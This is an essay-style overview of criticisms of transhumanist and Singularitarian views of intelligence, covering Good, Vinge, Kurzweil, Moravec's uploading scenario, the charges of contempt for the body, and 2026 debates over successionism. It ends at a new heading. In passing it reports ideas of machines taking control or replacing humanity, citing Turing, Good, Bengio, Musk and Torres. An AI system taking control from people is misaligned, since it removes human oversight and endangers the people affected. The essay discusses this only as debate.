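# Bodies, social life and superintelligence: the critique of transhumanist and Singularitarian ideas of intelligence

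## What the Singularity and transhumanism claim, and what critics dispute

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Singularitarians expect it to happen and think people should bring it about or steer it. The two ideas' histories are linked, many people hold both, and critics often treat them as a single creed.

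Critics object that transhumanists and Singularitarians look down on the body and on ordinary human life, and that this contempt distorts their account of intelligence. They say both movements picture intelligence as something a single mind could have without a body, relationships or politics. Defenders answer that people can want to change the body without hating it. They add that superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field, would have to include social and physical skill. A fair amount of the dispute depends on what the founders of these ideas wrote, which is often more cautious, and sometimes stranger, than current versions.

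### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument behind most talk of a Singularity comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine.
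2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses everybody.
3. So it can design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good called the runaway in step 4 an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in a collection of passages on the subject, Good had already written that an explosion might lead to Utopia or to extermination.

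Steps 2 and 3 are hard to fault if one accepts step 1. Critics of disembodied intelligence focus on step 1, because Good defined his machine by its results and didn't say what it would take to achieve them. He did consider one objection, from a speaker on British television, that nobody needs a machine merely as clever as a person because people can already make new human brains more cheaply by having children. Good offered a guess in reply, that if engineers could build a machine that clever at all, doubling the cost would probably get them an ultraintelligent one.

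Step 4 has a different gap. Suppose each generation of machines improves on its predecessor by *r* times the previous improvement. If the first improvement is *g*, the total is *g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* and so on. When *r* is below 1, this total never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is one half, for example, all the later generations together add no more than the first one did, and there is no explosion. When *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which assumes that *r* is at least 1. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the growth rate of cognitive reinvestment (how much more intelligence comes from putting intelligence back into making it) as an open problem. He also distinguished local explosions from distributed ones, so even a proponent of the idea allowed that the explosion might not happen inside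 one machine.

Good also gave the body and the teacher a role in his machine's education. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to learn by reward and punishment, much as a child does. It would need to handle ordinary language very well so that its instructor could teach it quickly. He thought teaching would be easier if the machine were something of a robot, because a robot's activity is concrete, but he didn't consider a body a requirement. Until the machine arrived, he expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and computers working in very close partnership.

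He also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The missed date does not refute his argument, which concerns what would happen if such a machine existed.

### What Vinge and Kurzweil added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew attention to what would follow Good's intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, while people can run "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that entities able to run such simulations faster still would leave people roughly as far behind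 as people left the animals.

Vinge worried more about minds that differ from ours in kind, which he called strongly superhuman, than about minds that are only faster. A human-like mind running a million times faster would be only "weakly" superhuman. He asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a sped-up dog would ever add up to a human insight. If it wouldn't, then humans are badly placed to forecast what a strongly superhuman mind would do.

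Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. In three of the four, people are part of what becomes superintelligent, which counts against the criticism that Singularitarians imagine only an isolated machine mind. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans.

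He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also acknowledged that he could be wrong if single neurons computed far more than most people supposed, because hardware progress would then level off before the event happened.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership and gave a different argument for it. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued from a trend in technology rather than from a machine that designs its successors. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so capability grows exponentially. He claimed that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would see on the order of twenty thousand years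 of progress at the pace of the early 2000s.

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil also expects people to merge with machines by extending their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and he puts the Singularity around 2045. Vinge described it as a wall across the future, but Kurzweil expects people to improve their own cognition quickly enough to adapt. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he explained how he arrived at 2029 as the year computers would match humans. He had estimated that this would take about a trillion calculations per second, and used his chart of computing prices to find when that much would be affordable.

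The growth in computing power is the well-supported part of the argument. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2005, a doubling roughly every seventeen months. But this trend doesn't show how calculations translate into human ability. Vinge reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. At Kurzweil's rate of doubling, it would take more than thirty years to cover the difference between those estimates. Some Singularitarians rejected forecasting from hardware trends. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of AI, gave no date and suspected that AI would need new insights in software, which faster chips would not provide. Kurzweil's forecasting record doesn't settle much,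 because he scored his own past predictions at 86 percent in 2010, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

### Wanting longer lives without expecting runaway machines

In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) traces the word to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, who wanted humanity to transcend itself through "techniques of spiritual development". The essay does not mention machines. In the 1960s the physics teacher Robert Ettinger proposed freezing the dead until science could revive them. The people this attracted became the core of a movement that took shape in California in the 1980s. The philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

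Farman takes the central claim of transhumanism to be that mind reduces to information, so that machines could be conscious and could eventually make flesh-and-blood people obsolete. That fits Kurzweil much better than Huxley. Farman also reports a division between "carbon-based" transhumanists, who want to improve living bodies, and "silicon-based" ones, who look to computation. Someone who hopes that gene therapy will let her live to 150 is a carbon-based transhumanist, and her hope doesn't depend on computers becoming much more intelligent than they are now.

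Someone can also take the prospect of superintelligence seriously and reject one of the boldest transhumanist projects. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has written a book warning about losing control of superintelligent machines. Yet he thinks whole brain emulation, or mind uploading (copying the functional organisation of a brain into a computer), is "obviously a bad idea", as an otherwise hostile essay in the magazine Current Affairs acknowledges. Kurzweil embraces both superintelligence and mind uploading, and because he is the most widely read of these writers, his combination is taken as the standard one. A criticism of him may not apply to Russell or Huxley at all.

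### Bodies, meanings and other people

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses, acts and is affected by the consequences. For example, a child touches a hot pan, feels pain and pulls her hand away. (Good used the phrase "physical embodiment" of meaning differently, to refer to how a brain stores meaning.) Embodied cognition is a family of theories that say thinking depends on, or partly consists of, bodily perception and action. Counting on one's fingers is a simple example.

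Grounding is a connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. The child's word "hot" now has this connection. A person who knew no Hungarian and had only a Hungarian dictionary, written in Hungarian, could learn which words go together without learning what any of them mean.

Substrate independence is the claim that a mind depends on a pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out. In the same way, a chess game remains the same game if the players move from a wooden board to a screen halfway through. Whether minds are like chess games in this respect is disputed. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought they were, and held that a person is the pattern and not the flesh. Vinge found general agreement at the 1992 workshop that minds can exist on non-biological substrates, but he noted that the participants were not a neutral sample, since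 they had come to discuss how to build a thinking machine.

Social intelligence is the ability to understand, cooperate with, persuade and live among other agents. People use it, for example, to recognize that a friend who says "I'm fine" is not fine. Collective intelligence is problem-solving ability that belongs to a group or culture rather than to any one member. A hospital can perform a heart transplant, though no one who works there could do it alone or make all the instruments. Vinge's example was Usenet, an early network of discussion boards where the people who ran computer systems traded advice. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would collapse under their own complexity without this "group mind".

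### Intelligence and consciousness

In this dispute, intelligence means what a system can do, and consciousness means whether it feels anything. A chess program can beat a grandmaster whether or not it is conscious. Good defined his machine by its intellectual performance and listed whether it could feel pain as a separate ethical problem. Vinge distinguished intelligence from consciousness less carefully, writing of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent as if one came with the other.

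An intelligence explosion requires only that machines perform well, whereas mind uploading, as a way to survive death, requires that the copy feel things and be the same person. An argument that silicon cannot feel would therefore rule out this kind of survival but not Good's ultraintelligent machine. *The Disappearing Human*, a 2017 article in the journal *Religions*, makes a similar distinction. It argues that human consciousness arises from the whole body, including the chemical messengers that link brain, gut and immune system, and that nobody could reproduce it in a computer without a significant loss to human identity. It allows, however, that artificial intelligence may be transferable.

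### Four claims that critics run together

Critics of the Singularity tend to move quickly among four statements:

- Transhumanists and Singularitarians despise the body and ordinary life. This is a claim about the attitudes of particular people.
- Intelligence needs a body.
- Intelligence is social, in that it depends on other agents and on what they pass on.
- People will stay involved in making and shaping AI. This is a forecast.

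Accusing transhumanists of contempt for the body does not show that intelligence needs one. *The Disappearing Human* accuses transhumanism of a Gnostic wish to escape the flesh (the ancient Gnostics thought of the body as a prison for something divine), yet its author can "readily envision a virtualized intelligence". People can hold an ugly attitude and a correct theory at the same time, so how Kurzweil feels about his body has no bearing on what a machine can do.

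The claim that intelligence requires a body also does not imply that it requires a society. An octopus, for example, hatches with no parent to teach it, lives mostly alone, and learns to open jars by working at them with its arms.

Even if intelligence is entirely social, the society it depends on need not include people. In a 1951 lecture quoted in the Current Affairs essay, Alan Turing described thinking machines that would be social without needing humans. He said they "would be able to converse with each other to sharpen their wits", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

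Kurzweil predicts that people will remain part of the process throughout the Singularity because they will have merged with the technology. This doesn't answer the charge of contempt, since in the same chapter he calls the human body frail and complains of its cumbersome upkeep. People can also be involved in a process without controlling it. According to the Current Affairs essay, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, earned a median wage of $2.75 an hour labelling the data that trained many machine-learning systems. Their work helped make AI but gave them no say in whose interests it would serve.

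## Do transhumanists despise the body and ordinary human life?

Critics who accuse transhumanists of contempt for the body keep citing the same few quotations, most of them from the 1980s and early 1990s. In context, some of these quotations are harsher than their reputation suggests, and others are much milder.

### Moravec's jelly and Hillis's monkey

The most notorious lines come from Hans Moravec, who worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University. His book *Mind Children* (1988) described how a surgeon might move a person into a computer, and Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, adapted the scene for a shorter piece. It runs roughly as follows:

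1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake and scans the top few millimetres of her brain.
2. It writes a program that models this layer and runs it on a computer beside the table, with the same inputs that the real tissue receives.
3. The patient holds a button. While she presses it, the program's output replaces the tissue's output, and she should notice no difference.
4. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the cells and goes down to the next layer.
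5. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out its hand, and the abandoned body "goes into spasms and dies". After a moment of darkness the patient opens her eyes in a new body.

Step 5 is hard to read as affectionate, but the patient does end up with a body, and she chooses its style and colour.

The phrase "mere jelly" appears in an earlier version of the same material, Moravec's (1986) *Dualism Through Reductionism*, which compared two views of what a person is. The first, body identity, defines a person as the stuff of a particular human body. Moravec preferred the second, pattern identity, which defines a person as "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". Preserving the process preserves the person, he argued, and "the rest is mere jelly". The words "and body" mean that the pattern he wanted to save included what the body does. But he wrote dismissively of the body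 itself, blaming resistance to the idea on people's attachment to an "irreplaceable piece of meat" and joking about the proper disposal of the leftover original.

Moravec's hopes for life after the operation bear more directly on ordinary human life. Uploaded people would think a thousand times faster, so in an awkward social situation they would have time to read a whole book of etiquette before responding. They would also turn down their own capacity for boredom. They would exchange memories with each other, and with whales and elephants, until each of them remembered mostly other people's experiences and nobody lasted very long as a separate individual. Moravec regarded this as progress. People who value a long marriage, or being one person for seventy years, have a stronger reason to object to these hopes than to any remark about the body as meat.

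The other standard quotation comes from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, in a 1992 interview with the *Whole Earth Review*. The writer Nicholas Carr reproduces it in *The other digital dualism*, a post on his blog Rough Type. Hillis called a human being a partnership between a "metabolic thing, which is the monkey that walks around" and an intelligent thing, which is "a set of ideas and culture". He said that what is good about humans "is the idea thing. It's not the animal thing."

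Hillis had a low opinion of the animal side of a person, but he counted culture as part of the valuable side, so he can't also have thought that the good part of a person is a solitary intellect. He told the interviewer that he would move into a new body at once if it would last 10,000 years, which means he wanted a better body rather than no body.

Mark Dery, a critic of the computer culture of those years, wrote of a "contempt for matter, most of all the body", and recorded that heavy users of the early internet called the body "meat". The hero of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* uses the word in the same way. This is good evidence of a mood but weak evidence about transhumanists, because many of the people who talked like this had no programme for changing the human species, and a novelist doesn't necessarily agree with his hero.

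### Five complaints

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) partly because Moravec's scenario shocked her. She wondered how somebody so intelligent could believe that a mind might leave its body and carry on unchanged. Her answer was historical. In the 1940s the engineer Claude Shannon needed a measure of information for telephone lines. If a source sends one of several messages with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then on Shannon's definition the average information per message, in bits, is

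*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The result of a fair coin toss gives one bit of information, whether somebody shouts it or sends it down a wire, and whether it decides who pays for lunch or who goes to prison. Shannon deliberately left out the medium and the meaning because a telephone company has to carry every message, whatever it is about.

Hayles then traced the definition to the Macy conferences, held between 1946 and 1953, where engineers, mathematicians, brain scientists and social scientists worked out a common theory of control and communication in animals and machines. Participants extended the idea from telephone lines to brains. Donald MacKay, a British physicist, proposed a rival definition that measured information by the change it produces in whoever receives it, which would have taken the receiver's body into account. Shannon's definition was much easier to calculate with, and it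 became the standard. By Moravec's time, people could think of information as a sort of fluid that flows between containers without loss, and of a person as information.

Hayles shows that people adopted this picture because it was convenient, and that they had an alternative. This should make anyone less confident that the picture is obvious, but it can't show that the picture is wrong about brains, since a convenient simplification is sometimes accurate.

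In *If I Can't Dance*, a 2009 essay on Astrogator's Logs, the biologist Athena Andreadis calls transhumanism and cyberpunk fiction "deeply anhedonic", meaning hostile to enjoyment. She says the worlds they imagine have few scents and hardly any plants, that food and sex come as pills or electric stimuli, and that most of the arts have withered. She compares enthusiasts for uploading to monks who fasted and flogged themselves, except that the "techno-monks" want to discard the body altogether. She also thinks that much learning happens through the body, a claim that belongs to theories of embodied cognition.

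Yet Andreadis supports genetic engineering, would like to live without fear of cancer or diabetes, and wouldn't mind having wings. In Farman's terms, she is close to being a carbon-based transhumanist who objects to the silicon-based ones. Some of her evidence comes from bleak fiction, which is often written as a warning. The charge of joylessness fits David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, especially badly because, as one of her readers pointed out, he wants to use technology to abolish suffering.

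The late David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture whom Rough Type quotes, accused Singularitarians of hidden dualism. Dualism, a doctrine associated with Descartes, holds that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. Golumbia wrote that Singularitarians "believe mind is special stuff, different from body" even though they claim to be strict materialists. Carr adds that their view combines extreme pride in humanity with extreme dislike of it, because it holds that people rank above the other animals thanks to their minds but are held back by their own animal bodies.

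Golumbia also distinguished intelligence from mind. He thought it obvious that machines were already more intelligent than people at mathematics and at retrieving information, but denied that they had minds. Carr concludes that the Singularitarian programme must fail, because the mind is as much the walking monkey as the part that computers can process. But Golumbia's distinction doesn't support such a broad conclusion. If a machine can be intelligent without having a mind, the argument counts only against uploading, and not against Good's intelligence explosion, which requires only intelligence.

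Seth Finkelstein, one of Carr's readers, thought this criticism resembled an earlier one, made by opponents of Darwin who accused him of self-hatred for saying that people descend from apes. A theory of what people are can sound like an insult without being one, and this may be true of the claim that the brain processes information.

Religious critics also make this charge. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil took over the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, history is about to bring the faithful from a corrupt world into a perfect one, where they will have glorified bodies. In the modern version, evolution brings about the change and people become software. Geraci finds the same alienation from the body in both. A critic in *The New Atlantis* compares uploading to a voodoo priest capturing a soul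 in a doll.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025 on artificial and human intelligence, bases its objection on the Catholic teaching that body and soul form a single nature. According to this teaching, intelligence belongs to the whole living person, and anyone who equates it with getting tasks done will end up valuing people by their output. The Church also teaches that the soul survives death, so a Catholic can't reasonably object to the mere idea that a mind might outlast its body, and has to argue instead that engineers who tried to copy a mind would copy the wrong thing.

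Christian writers disagree about whether transhumanists despise the body. *The Disappearing Human*, which compares transhumanism to Gnosticism, also discusses the theologian Calvin Mercer. He notes that the New Testament promises a resurrected body very different from the present one, and suggests that a person might therefore exist in a cyborg's body too. The same article places the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge at the extreme end of transhumanism. Bainbridge speculated that people may come to see their biological lives as "extended childhoods" before real life begins in cyberspace. This remark probably comes closest to contempt for ordinary life, though comparing life to childhood doesn't necessarily disparage it.

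The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman" and is less concerned with the body. At a conference in 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of losing control to superhuman AI, how a machine with no empathy, moral intelligence or capacity for conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. In her view, people who accept the label have already accepted a diminished idea of what a human being is. She thinks the label does this damage even when the speaker fears AI and has no wish to become a machine.

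Her complaint depends on how people hear the word "superhuman". An engineer can say that a crane has superhuman strength without suggesting that lifting is all there is to being human. But intelligence is closer than strength to what people admire in themselves, so the word might do harm when applied to intelligence. Bengio's warnings require only the narrower meaning, that a machine exceeds people in a particular ability.

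### Does substrate independence make someone a dualist?

Golumbia's charge is the most philosophical of the five, and it can be tested. Descartes held that the mind is a substance that has no physical properties and could exist without matter. Substrate independence requires only that more than one kind of material could carry a mind's pattern.

The claim that a mind doesn't depend on any particular body does not imply that it could exist without a body at all. Similarly, a wave can cross an ocean while each litre of water stays roughly where it was, so the wave still needs water even though it doesn't need any particular litre. A materialist can therefore consistently accept the first claim about minds and reject the second.

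Max More, who helped to found the modern transhumanist movement, makes more or less this reply in his essay "The Philosophy of Transhumanism". He says that many transhumanists are functionalists, who identify a mental state by what it does but still think that something physical has to do it. The position isn't peculiar to transhumanists. According to Geraci, most contributors to a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* agreed that the brain is a computer which another computer could in principle equal. Most also thought that this was centuries away, or that talk of a Singularity was misguided.

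Moravec, however, wrote that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", and in his 1986 essay he arrives at a dualist position in two steps.

The first begins with the story of the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw that they form fifty pairs, each adding up to 101, and answered 5,050 almost at once. Computer scientists can similarly transform programs to reach the same results by a very different route. Moravec imagined rewriting the program of an uploaded person until no part of it corresponded to any part of the original brain, and he held that the person would remain intact. "Soul is in the mathematical equivalence", he wrote. This is hard to reconcile with his own definition of a person as a pattern and a process, because Gauss got his answer by avoiding the process the teacher had in mind. If the process matters, a program that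 takes a shortcut to the same output might not be the same person.

In the second move, Moravec asked whether a mind needs hardware at all. If a book contained a complete description of a person, everything she would go on to feel would already be implicit in it, as a theorem is implicit in its axioms. Perhaps, then, she feels it even if nobody ever runs the description as a program. Moravec said he didn't think this was mere sophistry, but he wasn't prepared to take it further. Here the pattern no longer needs any matter to carry it, so Golumbia's accusation is fair to the last pages of this one essay, but people can accept substrate independence without following Moravec that far.

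Hillis's remark expresses a dualism of value, since he thought one part of a human being was worth more than the other. People make such rankings without any theory that mind and body are separate substances, as when they say they would rather lose a leg than their memory.

Uploading has harder problems than dualism. One is that the patient's button in Moravec's operation can't show whether the procedure preserves her experience, because it tests only the program's outputs. If the program sends the rest of her brain exactly the same signals as the tissue did, she will report feeling no difference, even if her experience is fading with each layer replaced.

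Another problem is copying. Moravec imagined a machine that transmits a person to two receivers, and he insisted that both arrivals would be that person, but that if they lived apart for a year, killing one would be the murder of a unique human being. But if each arrival is the same person as the traveller, then each is the same person as the other, and one person can't also be two. Moravec tried to resolve this by comparing people to messages. The sentence "I am not jelly" is one message however many books contain it, and it becomes two only when somebody changes a copy. On this view, nothing is lost if one of the arrivals is destroyed at the moment of reception. Moravec expected that arrival to object, and he attributed the objection to an "evolutionary hangover" from the days when everyone had a single copy. People who don't already share his view will probably agree with the objection.

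Critics and defenders of uploading can also disagree about which pattern to copy. If hormones and immune cells take part in thinking, as *The Disappearing Human* maintains, a perfect copy of the brain's wiring would leave out part of the mind. A defender of uploading can answer that the copy should include them too. The dispute is then about biology, and neither side has to be dualist.

### Wanting a different body

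Max More answered the charge of contempt in "True Transhumanism", a reply to the philosopher Don Ihde. He wrote that transhumanists want continual improvement, and that critics wrongly say they believe in perfection or paradise. They want people to be free to alter their bodies, which doesn't mean turning everybody into a machine. He admires the human body as a piece of engineering but thinks it has serious flaws. In "The Philosophy of Transhumanism" he adds that transhumanists typically want to choose the form of their bodies and perhaps to live in several different ones.

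That answers the charge of "hatred", but it may not satisfy Hayles or Andreadis. Someone can look after a car very well and still trade it in, and they dispute that we own our bodies in that way. Andreadis calls the body the mind's "major shaper and inseparable partner". To answer this objection, More would need to show that the body is replaceable, which admiring its engineering doesn't do.

In the 1990s, the designer Natasha Vita-More drew an entire replacement body, *Primo Posthuman*, with sharper senses, skin that can change its texture and tone, and parts that its owner can exchange. Someone who despised embodiment would be unlikely to spend years on such a project. But the design would not satisfy Andreadis, who complained that the transhumanist ideal is metal and ceramic, "hairless and poreless". Both women want to have a body, but they disagree about which bodies are worth having.

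The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg treats the question as one of rights rather than taste. He defends what transhumanists call morphological freedom, the right to alter one's own body or leave it alone. He derives it from a person's right to life and to her own body. If the body is hers, others may neither stop her from changing it nor force her to change it. A deaf woman may therefore have a cochlear implant, or refuse one without having to justify herself. Sandberg thinks the right would protect disabled people from pressure to become normal. Someone who held ordinary bodies in contempt would have little reason to defend people who want to keep them. However, a legal right to refuse enhancement is of limited use if employers come to prefer enhanced workers.

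The reply with the most moral weight appeals to illness. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010), who calls preserving brains for later uploading "a cure for death", opens *Killed by bad philosophy* with a patient whose aneurysm is too deep in the brain for ordinary surgery and whose doctor offers an untested procedure. One reader of Andreadis's essay told her he was open to uploading mainly because he had suffered from depression and severe cognitive problems. He said he could not bear the problems of being a vulnerable human. Moravec discussed a character in a novel by Vinge, an old woman with advanced senility who writes programs to replace her abilities as she loses them and hopes to finish before she dies.

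None of these people despises the body. They have, or imagine having, bodies that are failing them, and it would be unkind to tell them that their wish to escape is Gnosticism. Illness is a good reason to want a cure, but whether uploading would cure anybody depends on the problems in the previous section. A patient who rejects pattern identity will think that the uploading Hayworth offers would kill her and produce a good copy. Andreadis, who told another reader that her own body was degrading fast, hoped for a great deal from genetic engineering but nothing from uploading.

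In a last reply, some of the best-known advocates of uploading agree with their critics that a human mind needs a body, but deny that it has to be made of flesh. In their 2008 technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom included a simulated body among the parts an emulation would need. It would turn the brain's outgoing signals into movement, send sensations back, and give the emulated person an environment to move about in. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "a reinstantiated mind will need a body", because so much human thinking concerns physical needs and desires, though he thought a virtual body would be enough in a virtual world.

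### Human enhancement against successionism

In the autumn of 2026, the sharpest quarrel over contempt for humanity was between people whom outsiders usually put in the same camp. In October James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and has defended human enhancement for decades, attacked successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for machine minds to replace humanity. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) returns to a book in which the bioethicist Nicholas Agar argued against four transhumanists, including Hughes.

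Agar argued that people's values depend on what they are. Radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's, and even if they were kind, they would rule over people who couldn't understand them. Agar concluded that nobody has a reason to create them. Hughes now thinks this argument is strong against superintelligent machines but weak against enhanced humans.

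Hughes's reason is that enhanced people remain part of human society. People have already adopted eyeglasses, vaccines, statins and cochlear implants, and none of these created a new species with interests of its own. He imagines a woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Machine minds, by contrast, could be almost any kind of mind, and their makers admit that they don't understand them. Hughes therefore wants what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines, under which democratic states would decide whether to admit them and extend legal status as they earned trust.

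Gradual change alone isn't enough to support this argument, because Moravec's operation is gradual too. It proceeds a few millimetres at a time and ends with discarded tissue and a person who will soon exchange memories with whales. Hughes's example persuades because the woman still lives among her family and fellow citizens and can still fall ill. Hughes, a transhumanist, is placing a high value on ordinary human life, which would give him grounds to object to Moravec's future as well. Vocabulary is a poor guide to such views, because in the same essay Hughes asks why "meat bags" should veto minds that might feel and know more than they do, and a reader who judged by such phrases would group him with Moravec.

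The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), one of the movement's most hostile critics, makes nearly the same distinction in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Successionists would build new minds that displace humanity, while other transhumanists want posthumans to be "extensions of us", people who have enhanced or uploaded themselves. Torres doesn't think the difference should comfort anyone, because in either case, once posthumans ran the world, unmodified humans would be useless to them and would use up resources, so they would die out.

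Torres's argument is about consequences, and it may be right. It assumes that posthumans would keep only what they found useful, which Hughes expects gradual enhancement to prevent. If Torres is right, Hughes is too hopeful about what will happen to people, but he still doesn't despise them.

Some prominent people speak as if replacement would be a success. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success condition for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk didn't say what should happen to the bootloader. Moravec had been more explicit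 forty years earlier, concluding that in the long run it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on humanity's heritage alone or together with uploaded people.

People can also accept such a future without liking it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", only the best one he could still see. She found this way of thinking common in San Francisco, though her report is anecdotal. Such resignation may be as dangerous as contempt, but it is a different attitude and calls for a different answer.

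### How far the quotations reach

Geraci names four books, two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, as the principal texts of what he calls Apocalyptic AI. He also lists authors who depart from them, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. In response to the complaint that critics pick easy targets, Golumbia argued that quoting Kurzweil is fair because he is the leader of the movement and many of its strongest adherents regard him as one.

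The criticism is fair to Kurzweil and the people who follow him. But prominent authors aren't a random sample of a movement. They sell books partly because they put things strikingly, and "mere jelly" is more striking than a wish to cure a parent's arthritis. The problem gets worse as the group gets larger. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven outlooks, including transhumanism and Singularitarianism, and treats it as the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley, but a quotation from one of these outlooks is poor evidence about the other six. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh have written against the label, and they argued against it again in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast.

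The books did have an influence. Geraci reports that transhumanist organisations drew explicitly, though not exclusively, on Moravec and Kurzweil. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. That figure measures readership among hobbyists, who may have read Moravec and disagreed with him, not how transhumanists feel about their bodies. To find that out, a survey would have to ask transhumanists separately about attitudes that critics treat as one. It could ask whether they would want to live to 200 in a healthy biological body, whether they would still want to upload if they had that, and whether it would matter to them if no unmodified humans were left. Someone who answers yes to all three doesn't despise the body or humanity, but a collection of remarks about the body as "meat" wouldn't distinguish them from someone who does.

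The texts support only a fairly limited version of the charge. Moravec, Hillis and Kurzweil ranked the mind far above the body. Moravec and Bainbridge also looked forward to the end of much that people ordinarily care about, and the critics have a stronger case on this point than on the body. More, Vita-More and Sandberg want different bodies and the freedom to choose them, and Hughes wants enhanced people to go on living among their neighbours. A critic can describe all of them as despisers of the body only by counting every wish for improvement as contempt, which would include Andreadis's wish for wings.

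### Attitudes and forecasts

Attitudes can affect what happens. Geraci argues that the religious themes in these books matter whether or not the predictions come true, because they shape why governments and companies fund research. Someone indifferent to humanity's survival is also a bad choice to put in charge of a powerful technology. These are reasons to care what Moravec and Musk want, but not to think that a forecast is false.

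Moravec, for example, set out the arithmetic behind his own forecast in *After Life*. The retina delivers about a million results ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec used 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Computing had become a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. He calculated that at that rate a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

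Moravec's argument is open to several objections, none of which depends on how he felt about his body. The factor of 10,000 is a guess between two numbers that differ a hundredfold, and if chemical messengers do some of the brain's work, the total may be much too low. A computer powerful enough to run the right program would still need the program. Moravec also hoped for inexpensive general-purpose robots by about 2000, but they did not appear.

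Moravec's wishes do give a reason to check his figures more carefully. He wrote that he looked forward to "a few eons of exploring the universe", and that hope gave him a motive to find that the technology would arrive within his lifetime. But a critic who suspects that the motive affected the date still has to find the wrong number in his retina figures.

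## The view that intelligence needs a living, acting body

Many critics of the Singularity think Moravec was wrong about what intelligence is, and they care less about how he felt about his body. They think a mind that only computes would lack something that bodies provide. They base their arguments on skill, action, meaning and life, and they don't all mean the same thing by "body" or by saying that intelligence "needs" one.

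Somebody who says that intelligence needs a body may be making any of three claims:

- Having bodies is part of what caused human intelligence to develop as it did.
- A body is a useful aid in building or teaching an intelligent system. Good thought so when he guessed that his machine would be easier to teach if it were something of a robot.
- A body is strictly necessary, so that nothing could be intelligent without one.

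Only the claim of strict necessity rules out a disembodied superintelligence. Feathers are part of the reason birds can fly, but aeroplanes have none.

### Skill and tacit knowledge

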